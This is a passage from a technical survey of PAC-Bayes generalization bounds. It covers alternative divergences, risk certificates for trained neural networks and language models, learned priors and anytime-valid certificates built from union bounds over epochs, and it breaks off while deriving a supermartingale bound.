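The subset may be tiny compared with N. With only two examples, Livni and Moran's formula guarantees a useful subset only if log log N exceeds 10^11. So although the theorem rules out a PAC-Bayes explanation of why thresholds are learnable for every N and every distribution, it does not imply a bad certificate on any actual dataset. No single distribution is hard for all algorithms, because if the distribution is known, the prior can be uniform over a few well-spaced thresholds, and an algorithm that chooses among them has a small divergence.

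Reviewers of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) objected that the paper considered a loose PAC-Bayes bound, according to the meta-review on its NeurIPS page. The authors replied that Seeger's bound can fail too. This is correct because the theorem shows that the divergence itself is large, and the Bernoulli-KL form contains the same divergence.

### Replacing the divergence

Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds*, replace the KL divergence with one that they name after Zhang, Cutkosky and Paschalidis. With ρ(h) = Q(h)/P(h) and a constant c, it is

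D(Q, P; c) = E_P[ |ρ(h) − 1| √( ln(1 + c²(ρ(h) − 1)²) ) ].

Earlier attempts with other divergences had either used looser ones or lost the logarithmic dependence on δ. The new bound is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ and for all Q,

R(Q) ≤ R̂_n(Q) + [ √2 D(Q, P; √(2n)/δ) + 2 + √(ln(2√n/δ)) ] / √n.

It also holds for all n at once. The proof replaces Donsker and Varadhan's change-of-measure inequality with one based on exp(x²/2) instead of exp(x).

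The gain depends on the total variation distance TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to the same set of hypotheses. Up to logarithmic factors, D is at most of order √(KL · TV) + TV, whereas the square-root form contains √KL. Because TV is at most 1, the new bound is never worse in order of magnitude. It is much better when the posterior moves only a small part of the prior's weight but moves it very far.

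The constants matter at ordinary sample sizes. If a divergence of 200 comes from shifting a Gaussian by 20σ, TV is almost 1, and at n = 10,000 the new margin is 0.40, about four times the square-root form's 0.102. If the same divergence comes from a posterior that keeps 99% of the prior's weight and shifts the other 1% by 200σ, the new margin at n = 1,000,000 is 0.0082, against 0.0103 for the square-root form. Training usually concentrates the posterior on hypotheses that had very little prior weight, which makes TV close to 1. This happens in the thresholds example, so the new divergence does not fix the problem there.

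Kuzborskij and colleagues also prove a version for kl. Its divergence term is of order √KL · D, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with KL in the ordinary form. This is a smaller improvement than the first bound suggests, since squaring a margin proportional to D would give D². They leave open whether this gap can be closed and whether another divergence would do better still.

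## Certificates computed for trained neural networks

The examples so far took the empirical risk R̂_n(Q) as known. If Q is a distribution over the weights of a neural network, R̂_n(Q) is an average over infinitely many networks, so we cannot compute it exactly. Langford and Caruana (2001) estimated it by sampling networks from Q and added the sampling error to the bound. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used the same method to certify networks with many more weights than training examples. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues refined the procedure in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020), and much of the later work builds on theirs.

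### Training the posterior

The user first fixes a prior P, which gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution. The centres are the random values from which training will start, and all the weights share one standard deviation. Random centres are allowed because they do not depend on the data. The posterior Q is also Gaussian, but each weight has its own trainable centre and standard deviation, so a network with 10 million weights has 20 million trainable numbers. If a weight has centre μ₀ and variance b₀ under P, and centre μ₁ and variance b₁ under Q, it adds

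½ [ ln(b₀/b₁) + (μ₁ − μ₀)²/b₀ + b₁/b₀ − 1 ]

to KL(Q‖P). Q starts out equal to P, with a divergence of zero.

Training minimises a PAC-Bayes bound by gradient descent. At each step the program draws a standard normal number v for every weight, sets the weight to μ₁ + v√b₁, and computes the loss of the resulting network on a batch of examples. With v fixed, the loss is a deterministic function of μ₁ and b₁, so backpropagation gives its gradient with respect to both. The formula above gives the divergence without sampling.

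### Sampling networks and inverting twice

After training, the user draws m networks from Q and averages their error rates on the n examples. Call this average R̂_n(Q̂_m). The m error rates are independent, lie between 0 and 1 and have mean R̂_n(Q), so a test-set bound applies, with sampled networks in place of test examples. With probability at least 1 − δ′ over the sampling,

R̂_n(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹( R̂_n(Q̂_m), ln(2/δ′)/m ).

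The 2 covers errors in both directions, although a certificate needs only one. Since kl⁻¹ increases with its first argument, this upper limit can replace R̂_n(Q) in the Bernoulli-KL bound:

R(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹( kl⁻¹( R̂_n(Q̂_m), ln(2/δ′)/m ), [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n ).

By a union bound, the result holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. In the running example, suppose the sampled networks have an average error rate of 0.05, and the user splits the total failure probability, also 0.05, into 0.04 for the data and 0.01 for the sampling.

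| Sampled networks m | Upper limit on R̂_n(Q) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.076 | 0.141 |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.117 |
| 150,000 | 0.052 | 0.110 |
| no sampling error | 0.050 | 0.107 |

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues sampled 150,000 networks, as Dziugaite and Roy had done, with δ = 0.025 and δ′ = 0.01. Each network must classify every example, so 30,000 examples require 4.5 billion classifications.

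### Why training and certification use different bounds

The bound used in training usually differs from the one used to compute the final certificate. A network's error rate is a step function of its weights, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss has no upper limit, so they raise any probability below 0.00001 to that value and divide the loss by ln(100,000), about 11.5, to keep it between 0 and 1. They also replace the kl inversion with an explicit formula. After training, they compute the certificate from the actual error rate and the two inversions, which is valid because the theorem holds for every Q, whatever objective produced it.

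In one network the rescaled cross-entropy was 0.028 while the error rate was 0.095, so the training objective gave too little weight to mistakes compared with the divergence. García-Pérez and colleagues found that the two losses are nearly proportional during training, and they multiply the gradient of the cross-entropy by a running estimate of the ratio. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, this lowered the certificate from 0.356 to 0.325 when they followed the gradient of the exact kl certificate.

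An older remedy multiplies the divergence in the training objective by a constant found by trial and error. García-Pérez and colleagues explain that this works because the gradient of each objective is a weighted sum of the loss gradient and the divergence gradient, and its direction depends only on the ratio of the two weights. With the right constant, any of the objectives can therefore lead to the same minimum. In their experiments, the quadratic bound, the mixed-rate bound and the exact kl gradient all reached a certificate of 0.315 once the constant was tuned.

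### Which training objective gave the tightest certificates

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the same networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (50,000 training photographs in ten classes) with the square-root form, the λ-bound and the quadratic bound. The table gives the final kl certificate for some of their networks, with the test error of the randomised predictor in brackets. A "learned" prior was trained on part of the data.

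| Network and prior | Square-root | λ-bound | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, data-free | 0.3304 (0.1411) | 0.3275 (0.0732) | 0.3155 (0.0921) |
| MNIST, convolutional, data-free | 0.2277 (0.0869) | 0.2202 (0.0397) | 0.2165 (0.0513) |
| MNIST, fully connected, learned on 50% | 0.0284 (0.0230) | 0.0354 (0.0196) | 0.0279 (0.0202) |
| MNIST, convolutional, learned on 50% | 0.0166 (0.0123) | 0.0186 (0.0106) | 0.0155 (0.0104) |
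| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, learned on 50% | 0.1954 (0.1686) | 0.2707 (0.1618) | 0.2174 (0.1668) |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, learned on 70% | 0.1667 (0.1475) | 0.2121 (0.1437) | 0.1806 (0.1463) |

The quadratic bound gave the tightest certificates on MNIST, and the square-root form gave the tightest in all six CIFAR-10 settings. The λ-bound usually gave the lowest test error. With Laplace instead of Gaussian distributions over the weights, the square-root form also gave the tighter certificate on MNIST for the convolutional network with a learned prior, 0.0155 against 0.0167.

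Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to Pinsker's inequality, which is the better relaxation when the true risk is above ¼. That explanation does not fit well, because the rescaled cross-entropy they minimised was below 0.1 on these networks. A simpler explanation may be how far each posterior moved from the prior, which was already a good classifier. For the 15-layer network with 70% of the data used for the prior, KL(Q‖P)/n was 0.0003 after training with the square-root form, 0.0028 with the quadratic bound and 0.0133 with the λ-bound. The square-root form gave the tightest certificate, and the λ-bound gave the lowest test error.

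### Priors learned on part of the data

With a data-free prior, the divergence reflects the full distance the weights move from their random initial values during training. Training the prior's centre on n₀ of the n examples can reduce this distance. The empirical risk and complexity term in the certificate are then computed from only the other n − n₀ examples, and the certificate is valid because the prior does not depend on them. The posterior starts at the learned prior and may still train on all n examples.

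For the fully connected network trained on MNIST with the quadratic objective, this reduced KL(Q‖P)/n from 0.138 to 0.001 and the certificate from 0.3155 to 0.0279. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the prior by ordinary empirical risk minimisation and needed dropout, which switches off random units during training, because the prior overfitted easily. The posterior did not overfit, even after 1,000 passes over the data.

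Training the prior on some of the examples leaves fewer for the bound. In the running example, suppose half of the 10,000 examples train the prior and the empirical risk on the other half is still 0.05. The certificate improves if the divergence falls from 200 to less than 96. If it falls to 5, the certificate is 0.067 instead of 0.107. If 9,000 examples train the prior, the certificate is 0.080 even with zero divergence, because only 1,000 examples remain for the bound. Using too few examples to train the prior also weakens the certificate. On CIFAR-10, raising the share used to train the prior from 50% to 70% lowered the 15-layer network's certificate from 0.195 to 0.167, because the better prior more than made up for having 10,000 fewer examples in the bound.

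The printed certificates for learned priors look slightly too small. The convolutional network on MNIST had an empirical risk of 0.0127, and 30,000 examples remained for the bound. The second inversion then gives at least 0.0157, even with zero divergence, but the printed certificate is 0.0155. The printed values are consistent with dividing the complexity term by all 60,000 examples. Dividing by 30,000 gives 0.016 to 0.017. For the 15-layer CIFAR-10 network, dividing by 15,000 gives 0.171 to 0.176 instead of the printed 0.167. The certificates are still tight, but a difference as small as 0.0279 versus 0.0284 is too small to be meaningful.

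Choosing the best prior from a grid also requires a correction, because the theorem covers every Q but only one P. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried seven prior standard deviations and up to 30 ways of training the prior, but left out the union bound over these choices. They point out that even 42 million combinations would add only 0.0006 to the complexity term. The 210 priors here would add 0.0002, and both corrections together raise the 0.0155 to about 0.017.

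### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Certificates without a learned prior have improved slowly. On MNIST, García-Pérez and colleagues reached 0.315 in 2025, almost the same as the 0.3155 that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had obtained for the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing has an error of 0.9, the best data-free certificate from García-Pérez and colleagues is 0.738, for a four-layer network with about 10,000 weights. Networks with about 12,000 and 316,000 weights reached 0.756 and 0.758, but for still larger ones the posterior never moved away from the prior. García-Pérez and colleagues present these certificates as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, which is true at most for data-free priors.

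The figures are far lower with learned priors. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, report a certificate of 0.0228 and a test error of 0.0082 for a convolutional network on MNIST. For ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, the certificate is 0.140 and the test error 0.113. The divergence for ResNet18 was only 1.6, and the logarithm in the complexity term was about 10.

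*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to reinforcement learning. An actor-critic agent has one network that chooses actions and others that predict future reward. Tasdighi and colleagues trained such agents to control five simulated robots, froze the policies and ran each for 100 episodes. They then trained a network with Gaussian weights to predict the discounted total reward that follows from each state, using the square-root form as the objective and kl bounds for the certificate. The certificate bounds the squared error of these predictions, not the chance that the robot falls. The researchers kept only every third or fifth state in an episode, which weakens the dependence between states but does not remove it, so the theorem's independence assumption holds only approximately.

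They also tested a way of using the prior's data in the certificate, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024 as recursive PAC-Bayes. Let Q₁ be the posterior from the first part of the data, which serves as the prior for the next posterior Q₂. The risk of Q₂ is then

R(Q₂) = [ R(Q₂) − ½ R(Q₁) ] + ½ R(Q₁).

The user bounds the bracket on the second part of the data with a split-kl bound, and R(Q₁) on all the data. With more parts, the user repeats the same step. In the tables of overall bounds from Tasdighi and colleagues, a single split into halves gave a lower certificate than six-step recursion in 55 of the 75 combinations of robot, skill level and training run. This does not support their conclusion that deeper recursion generally gives tighter certificates. For one expert policy on the Half-Cheetah robot, the test error was 0.033 and the certificates were 0.107 with a data-free prior,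 0.046 with a single split and 0.064 with six steps. On the harder Humanoid robot, the test error was 0.107 and the certificates were 0.268, 0.229 and 0.269, in the same order.

Certificates for large language models usually keep the pretrained model fixed and certify only a small change to it. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certify Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, after further training that rewards answers a program can check. Their prior gives more weight to updates with shorter descriptions, so an update that fits in C bits costs roughly C ln 2, in place of the divergence. The result covers a single model rather than a randomised predictor. If the user trains on n prompts, then tests the model on n₀ of them with g random answers each, the certified accuracy is the measured accuracy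 minus

√( ln(3/δ)/(2n₀) ) + (1 + 1/√g) √( [C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ)]/(2n) ).

A language model draws its words at random, and the distribution of its answers depends on the model. Zhu and colleagues therefore write each answer as a fixed function of the prompt, the model and random noise whose distribution is the same for every model. The noise can then be treated in the proof in the same way as the data.

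They used n₀ = 4,096, g = 64 and 456,285 mathematics questions. For an update of 4,000 bits, the first term would then be 0.022 and the second 0.062. To make the update this short, they trained a large update freely, then trained a much smaller one to imitate it, with each of its numbers rounded to one of five values. Only the bits of the smaller update enter the bound. It kept 84–97% of the large update's accuracy.

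In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the certified accuracy is 6 to 11 percentage points below the small model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. Nobody has shown that such short updates work for much larger models, and the guarantee does not cover prompts from a different distribution. The bound has the square-root form, so a kl version could be tighter where the accuracy is far from one half.

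*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that bounds with uninformative priors can be vacuous even for objects as small as prompts, and therefore uses priors that favour plausible prompts. A uniform prior over prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives a divergence of 230. With 200 examples and an empirical risk of 0.05, the certificate is then 0.76.

### The test-set objection

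García-Pérez and colleagues leave learned priors out of their study because, on tasks as hard as CIFAR-10, they see the method as a more complicated train-test split, in which the posterior stays close to the prior and predicts no better. Results for learned priors largely support this view. The 15-layer prior trained on 70% of CIFAR-10 had a test error of 0.149. If its error on the 15,000 unused training images was the same, a Chernoff test-set bound with the same total failure probability would certify it at 0.157, below the 0.167 for the best PAC-Bayes posterior. The convolutional MNIST prior would have a test-set certificate of 0.012, compared with 0.0155 from PAC-Bayes.

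The same holds for large models. Holding back 4,096 of the 456,285 mathematics questions would remove less than 1% of the training data and give a margin of 0.019, whatever the length of the update.

Bazinet and colleagues certified ordinary networks, which have fixed weights. They bound the risk of a simpler surrogate model and add an upper bound on how often the two models disagree, which they estimate on unlabelled data. For a ResNet18 with a test error of 0.058, a PAC-Bayes surrogate gave a certificate of 0.281. The tightest certificate, 0.174, came from a surrogate trained on a random subset of the data and certified on the rest with a test-set bound. If the roughly 9,000 images used to measure disagreement were labelled, testing the original network on them directly would give a bound of about 0.066, so the method makes sense only where labels are scarce.

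Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues defend the approach as a more efficient use of data, because their posterior trains on all the examples, including those used to compute the certificate. The certificate also replaces the validation set for choosing settings, and in more than 600 training runs on MNIST it rose and fell with the test error. The posterior sometimes improves on the prior, as in a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network with half of the data used for the prior, where training with the λ-bound lowered the test error from 0.252 to 0.231. But that posterior's certificate was 0.373, while the posterior trained with the square-root bound had a certificate of 0.290 and a test error of 0.254.

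Training on every example therefore helps, but on datasets of this size the gain is too small to make up for the looser bound. The argument for it is stronger when examples are scarce. In the 30-example experiments of Foong and colleagues, the PAC-Bayes predictor had a looser certificate but only about half the true risk.

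## Dividing the failure probability among geometric epochs

The certificates so far assume a sample size fixed before the data arrived. Often the data come in a stream, and the user would like to recompute the certificate after every batch and stop as soon as it is low enough. The fixed-n theorems do not cover this. A union bound over sample sizes extends them to this case, and loosens them only slightly when the posterior's divergence from the prior is large.

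### Why monitoring breaks a fixed-n certificate

By the law of the iterated logarithm, a user who monitors a fixed-n certificate for long enough will see it fail, even for a single untrained hypothesis. How soon this happens depends on how often the user looks. If the true risk is ½, Hoeffding's certificate is false when the empirical risk falls more than √(2 ln(1/δ)) standard deviations below ½. For δ = 0.05, this threshold is 2.45 standard deviations, and the probability of exceeding it at any one large sample size is about 0.7%, well within the permitted 5%.

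Suppose the user computes the certificate at n = 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 and so on. At each look 99% of the data are new, so the looks are nearly independent, and each has about a 0.7% chance of producing a false certificate. A user who looks after every example tends to get a false certificate much sooner. If we approximate the running average by Brownian motion, the chance that at least one certificate is false between 100 and 1,000,000 examples is roughly 18%.

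The law of the iterated logarithm also gives the size of these excursions. For a hypothesis with true risk r and any c below 1, the gap between true and empirical risk exceeds

c √( 2r(1 − r) ln ln n / n )

at infinitely many sample sizes, with probability 1. For r = ½ and c close to 1, this curve is almost √(ln ln n/(2n)), which is Hoeffding's margin with ln ln n in place of ln(1/δ). It overtakes the margin once n passes e^(1/δ), or about 485 million for δ = 0.05. Choosing a smaller δ only postpones the crossing. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) draws the same conclusion for the Chernoff bound: no boundary with a fixed confidence level has a useful limit on the probability of ever crossing it.

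The mistake is common outside learning theory. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes companies that compare two versions of a website and monitor the results continuously as visitors arrive, using intervals meant for a fixed sample size.

An anytime-valid certificate holds for all sample sizes at once with total failure probability δ, so in the theorem "for all n" moves inside the probability, next to "for all Q". Howard and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the certificate holding with probability at least 1 − δ under every stopping rule. A bound that holds at every n holds at whichever n the user stops. Conversely, if the bound failed at some n with probability above δ, the rule "stop at the first failure" would stop at a false certificate with probability above δ. No user could follow that rule without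 knowing the true risk, but the guarantee must hold for every stopping rule, including this one.

Repeated checks need this stronger guarantee only when n changes between them. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) gives the example of "peeking", in which a user checks how well a model generalises after the first pass of training and stops early if the answer is poor. If every check uses the same n examples, the fixed-n theorem already covers this, since each checkpoint of the training run is another posterior.

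### A share of δ for every sample size

One can repair this directly by choosing, before seeing any data, positive numbers δ₁, δ₂, δ₃, … that add up to at most δ, and applying the fixed-n theorem at each n with δₙ in place of δ. The bound at sample size n then fails with probability at most δₙ, so the probability that it fails at one or more sample sizes is at most δ. The failures at different sample sizes need not be independent. The prior may also differ from one sample size to the next, if the user fixes all the priors in advance.

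A convenient choice is

δₙ = δ / (n(n + 1)).

Since 1/(n(n + 1)) = 1/n − 1/(n + 1), the first N shares add up to δ(1 − 1/(N + 1)), and all the shares together add up to δ. Dividing δ this way adds ln(n(n + 1)) to the numerator of the complexity term, an increase of 18.4 at n = 10,000.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses these same shares with the Bernoulli-KL form, in a setting where a model can use more computation to answer a question. The paper also warns that if the user picks a configuration with the help of the calibration inputs, even without labels, and puts all the prior weight on it, the empirical loss can be 0 while the true loss is 1.

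Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues state the repair as a general theorem, which they call folklore. Suppose that for every n and every failure probability β, a bound holds with probability at least 1 − β. Then setting β = 6δ/(π²n²) at each sample size n makes the bound hold at all n simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof is again a union bound, and the failure probabilities sum to δ because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. This choice of β adds 2 ln(πn/√6) to the numerator, which is 18.9 at n = 10,000.

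The theorem applies to any fixed-n bound, but the result is useful only if the bound depends on δ logarithmically. For example, some PAC-Bayes bounds for losses with bounded variance have a margin proportional to 1/√(nδ). Replacing δ with 6δ/(π²n²) makes that margin proportional to √(n/δ), which grows with n.

The user must also fix the shares in advance, and any share given to a sample size at which they don't evaluate the bound is wasted. A user who plans to evaluate it only after every 1,000 examples can give the j-th evaluation the share δ/(j(j + 1)). At n = 10,000 this adds ln 110 ≈ 4.7 to the numerator instead of 18.4.

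### Epochs and the two-stage budget

Most of the literature organises the shares by epochs, a device that Howard and colleagues trace back to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967. Fix a base b greater than 1. Epoch k, for k = 0, 1, 2, …, contains the sample sizes n with

b^k ≤ n < b^(k+1).

Every n belongs to exactly one epoch, the one with k = ⌊log_b n⌋, the whole-number part of log_b n. With b = 2 the epochs are {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6, 7} and so on. The budget then has two stages:

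1. Epoch k receives δ_k = δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)).
2. Each of the N_k sample sizes in epoch k receives an equal share, δ_k/N_k.

The N_k shares of δ_k/N_k in epoch k add up to δ_k. Since 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) = 1/(k + 1) − 1/(k + 2), the sum of the epoch budgets δ_k over all k telescopes to δ. If b is close to 1, some early epochs contain no whole number, and their budgets go unused.

The fixed-n Bernoulli-KL theorem with failure probability δ_k/N_k at each n now gives

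Pr( for all n ≥ 1 and all Q: kl(R̂_n(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln( 2√n (k + 1)(k + 2) N_k / δ )] / n ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where k is the epoch that contains n. By Pinsker's inequality, the square-root form holds on the same event:

R(Q) ≤ R̂_n(Q) + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln( 2√n (k + 1)(k + 2) N_k / δ )] / (2n) ).

The user may recompute either certificate after every example, with a new posterior each time, and stop on any grounds.

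Other epoch budgets are also valid if they sum to at most δ. *Time-Uniform Confidence Spheres for Means of Random Vectors* (2023) gives epoch k the fraction 1/(1.645(k + 1)²) of δ, where 1.645 is π²/6 rounded up.

### What the split costs

Compared with the fixed-n bound, the numerator grows by

ln((k + 1)(k + 2)) + ln N_k.

The first term is needed because the user could stop in any epoch, and the second because they could stop at any sample size within it. With b = 2, epoch k contains 2^k sample sizes, which is at most n, so the second term is at most ln n. Since k is about ln n/ln 2, the first term is about 2 ln ln n plus a constant. The total is roughly ln n + 2 ln ln n.

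Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues mention a direct allocation of the same order, δₙ = δ/(n ln²(6n)), which they credit to Emilie Kaufmann and colleagues. It adds ln n + 2 ln ln(6n) to the numerator, and the table gives the amount for each allocation.

| Share of sample size n | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 | n = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ/(n(n + 1)) | 9.2 | 18.4 | 27.6 | 41.4 |
| 6δ/(π²n²) | 9.7 | 18.9 | 28.1 | 41.9 |
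| δ/(n ln²(6n)) | 8.3 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 27.0 |
| Epochs with b = 2 | 8.2 | 14.4 | 19.2 | 26.9 |

The last two rows are close because they divide δ in almost the same way. The two-stage budget gives each sample size n in epoch k a failure probability of δ/(2^k (k + 1)(k + 2)), which is about δ/(n log₂² n), rounded to stay constant across the epoch. The epochs make the budget easier to state and sum, but the union bound inside each epoch still adds about ln n to the logarithmic term.

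No division of δ among individual sample sizes can do much better. If the division added less than ln n + c to ln(1/δ) for some constant c and all n, every share would be at least a fixed multiple of 1/n, so the shares would have an infinite sum. To avoid the ln n, the proof must not use a separate failure event for each sample size in an epoch. It can, for example, bound the whole epoch with a single event.

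In the running example with b = 2, n = 10,000 lies in epoch 13, which runs from 8,192 to 16,383 and contains 8,192 sample sizes. Assigning the epoch its share of the failure probability adds ln(14 × 15) = 5.3 to the numerator, and dividing that share among the epoch's sample sizes adds ln 8,192 = 9.0. Together they raise the numerator by 14.4, from 208.3 to 222.7, which has only a small effect on the certificates.

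| Certificate | n fixed in advance | Valid at every n |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli-KL, empirical risk 0 | 0.0206 | 0.0220 |
| Bernoulli-KL, empirical risk 0.02 | 0.0627 | 0.0647 |
| Bernoulli-KL, empirical risk 0.05 | 0.1071 | 0.1095 |
| Square-root margin | 0.1021 | 0.1055 |

The user needs about 700 more examples, or 7%, to match the fixed-n certificate. The choice of base hardly matters in this version, since the added amount is 14.8 with b = 10 and 16.0 with b = 1.1. The theorem applies separately at each n, so the bound uses the current sample size even when the base is large.

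Researchers disagree about whether this loss of tightness is acceptable. Chugg and colleagues write that naive union bounds over time fall short "theoretically, practically, and aesthetically". Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues reply in effect that martingale methods, which avoid the union bound, remove only a logarithmic factor from high-probability PAC-Bayes bounds.

The extra 14.4 from the union bound matters little when KL(Q‖P) is 200. If the posterior equals the prior, it raises the numerator from 8.3 to 22.7, and the user needs almost three times as many examples for the same margin. For one hypothesis with Hoeffding's bound, the numerator rises from 3.0 to 17.4, nearly six times as much. Posteriors trained from a learned prior often have a divergence of only a few units, so the union bound loosens their bounds considerably.

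*Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) compares two ways of establishing that a single mean is above zero. With only a mean to estimate, there is no divergence term to obscure the effect of dividing the failure probability. A separate interval for every sample size, each with its own share of the failure probability, needed 880 observations, while a method designed for all sample sizes together needed 246. The paper attributes the difference to the strong dependence between neighbouring intervals. In the running example, the averages at the two ends of epoch 13 have a correlation of about 0.71, and those at consecutive sample sizes are almost identical, but the union bound still counts 8,192 separate chances of failure.

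The union bound still requires every assumption of the fixed-n theorem. If earlier results influence which data the user collects next, the examples are no longer independent draws, and dividing δ differently does not fix this. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues see handling such data as the main advantage of martingale methods.

### An application to shifted data

Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, use a two-stage budget to certify a predictor on source data when it will be used on target data. Under covariate shift, the source and target data have different input distributions, but the probability of each label given the input is the same. The density ratio of an example is its probability density under the target distribution divided by its density under the source distribution. Weighting each source loss by this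 ratio makes the average an unbiased estimate of the target risk.

Enabe and Provasi train a neural network to estimate the ratio, then treat the weighted loss as an ordinary loss in a PAC-Bayes bound. The network must be fixed independently of the certification sample, and the weighted loss must lie between 0 and 1. The bound applies to the weighted source risk, and the error in the estimated ratio enters as a separate bias term.

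Their epochs start at a minimum monitoring time n₀, so that epoch k runs from n₀b^k up to n₀b^(k+1). Its budget is

δ_k = δ(b − 1)/b^(k+1),

a geometric series with sum δ, and each sample size in the epoch receives an equal share. The experiments use b = 2, n₀ = 100 and δ = 0.05.

With b = 2, epoch k contains n₀2^k sample sizes, so each one's share is δ/(n₀2^(2k+1)). Since 2^k is within a factor of two of n/n₀, this adds about 2 ln n − ln n₀ to the numerator. The added amount is 13.6 at n = 10,000, slightly less than the 14.4 above because sample sizes below 100 get no share of δ. At n = 1,000,000 it is 23.3, compared with 19.2 when epoch k's budget is δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)).

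Enabe and Provasi describe the overhead as of order √(ln ln n), but their formula does not support this. The epoch budget alone contributes (k + 1) ln 2, which is already about ln(n/n₀). This contribution would be of order ln ln n only if the epoch budgets shrank no faster than a power of 1/k, and even then splitting each budget equally within its epoch would add ln n.

The first experiment simulates normally distributed inputs with a shifted mean, so the true ratio and target risk are known. Enabe and Provasi computed the certificate with the true ratio for sample sizes from 100 to 1,000 and repeated this 100 times. The certificate was never below the target risk of about 0.02. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.12 at n = 100 and from 0.03 to 0.05 at n = 1,000.

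These values seem to come from a procedure with a weaker guarantee than the theorem's. As described, the experiment applies the fixed-n bound at level δ_k to every sample size in an epoch, with no mention of splitting δ_k equally among them. With the split, the Bernoulli-KL certificate at n = 100 would be at least 0.124 even with zero empirical loss, since the divergence is 1.93 and the epoch contains 100 sample sizes. Without it, the union bound covers only one sample size per epoch. No failures occurred in 100 runs, which is encouraging, but the theorem does not cover this version.

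The second experiment uses six splits of real data. One separates earlier from later months of a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing campaigns, and the other five train on census data from one US state and test on another. To keep the weighted loss between 0 and 1, Enabe and Provasi clip the weights at 5, divide them by 5, and then multiply the certificate by 5. This loosens the certificate. With the running example's numerator of 222.7, a weighted empirical risk of 0.05 becomes 0.01, the inversion gives 0.047, and the final certificate is 0.235. Unweighted losses with the same empirical risk would give 0.110.

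The paper evaluated the anytime certificate at up to six sample sizes, from 1,000 to 32,000, with ten random seeds. These sample sizes all fall in different epochs, so the missing division of the failure probability does no harm here, but checking at most six sizes is a mild test of a guarantee for every n. On four of the data splits, the certificate was always above the measured target error. This held in 77% of cases for the move from California to South Dakota, and in only one case out of 40 for the bank data. The paper reports the median over the splits, 100%, as meeting its target of 90%, though it also gives the figures for each split.

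Enabe and Provasi attribute the failures to a change in the proportion of positive labels, which rose from 8.7% to 50.6% in the bank data. For certificates computed at a single sample size, coverage was 100% on the three splits where that proportion was stable, but 40%, 30% and 0% on the splits where it changed by 6, 14 and 42 percentage points. This pattern fits their explanation that the relation between inputs and labels had changed, which a ratio based on inputs alone cannot correct. But the proportion of positive labels can also change because the inputs do, and a poorly estimated or heavily clipped ratio would cause failures too. A union bound over sample sizes cannot protect against any of these errors, because collecting more source data does not remove them.

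## One event per epoch: maximal inequalities and the choice of base

A maximal inequality bounds the probability that a sequence of random numbers ever rises above a given level. The two-stage union bound needs a separate event for each sample size, but a maximal inequality lets one event cover every sample size in an epoch, so δ is split only among the epochs. Chugg and colleagues use maximal inequalities to prove anytime-valid versions of both standard forms. Their bounds add very little to the numerator of the complexity term, but they divide by the sample size at the start of the epoch instead of the current one.

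### Supermartingales and Ville's inequality

A supermartingale is a sequence of random quantities M₀, M₁, M₂, … whose expected next value, given everything observed so far, is never more than the current value. The usual example is the wealth of a gambler who plays games that are fair or unfavourable. If the wealth cannot fall below zero, Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits the chance that it ever becomes large:

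Pr( M_n ≥ u for some n ≥ 0 ) ≤ E[M₀] / u.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches u, or after N rounds if it has not. Stopping early cannot make the games favourable, so the expected final wealth is at most E[M₀]. By Markov's inequality, the final wealth is at least u with probability at most E[M₀]/u, for every N. A gambler who starts with 1 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20.

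The linear gap gives a supermartingale for each hypothesis. Let λ now be a weight per example, so that λn takes the place of the λ in Catoni's bound, and let

M_n(h) = exp( λn(R(h) − R̂_n(h)) − nλ²/8 ).

Each new example multiplies M_n(h) by exp(λ(R(h) − ℓ(h, Z)) − λ²/8), whose mean is at most 1 by Hoeffding's inequality. The average of M_n(h) over the prior is also a supermartingale, because the prior is fixed. It starts at 1, so by Ville's inequality it ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The change-of-measure inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all n and all Q,

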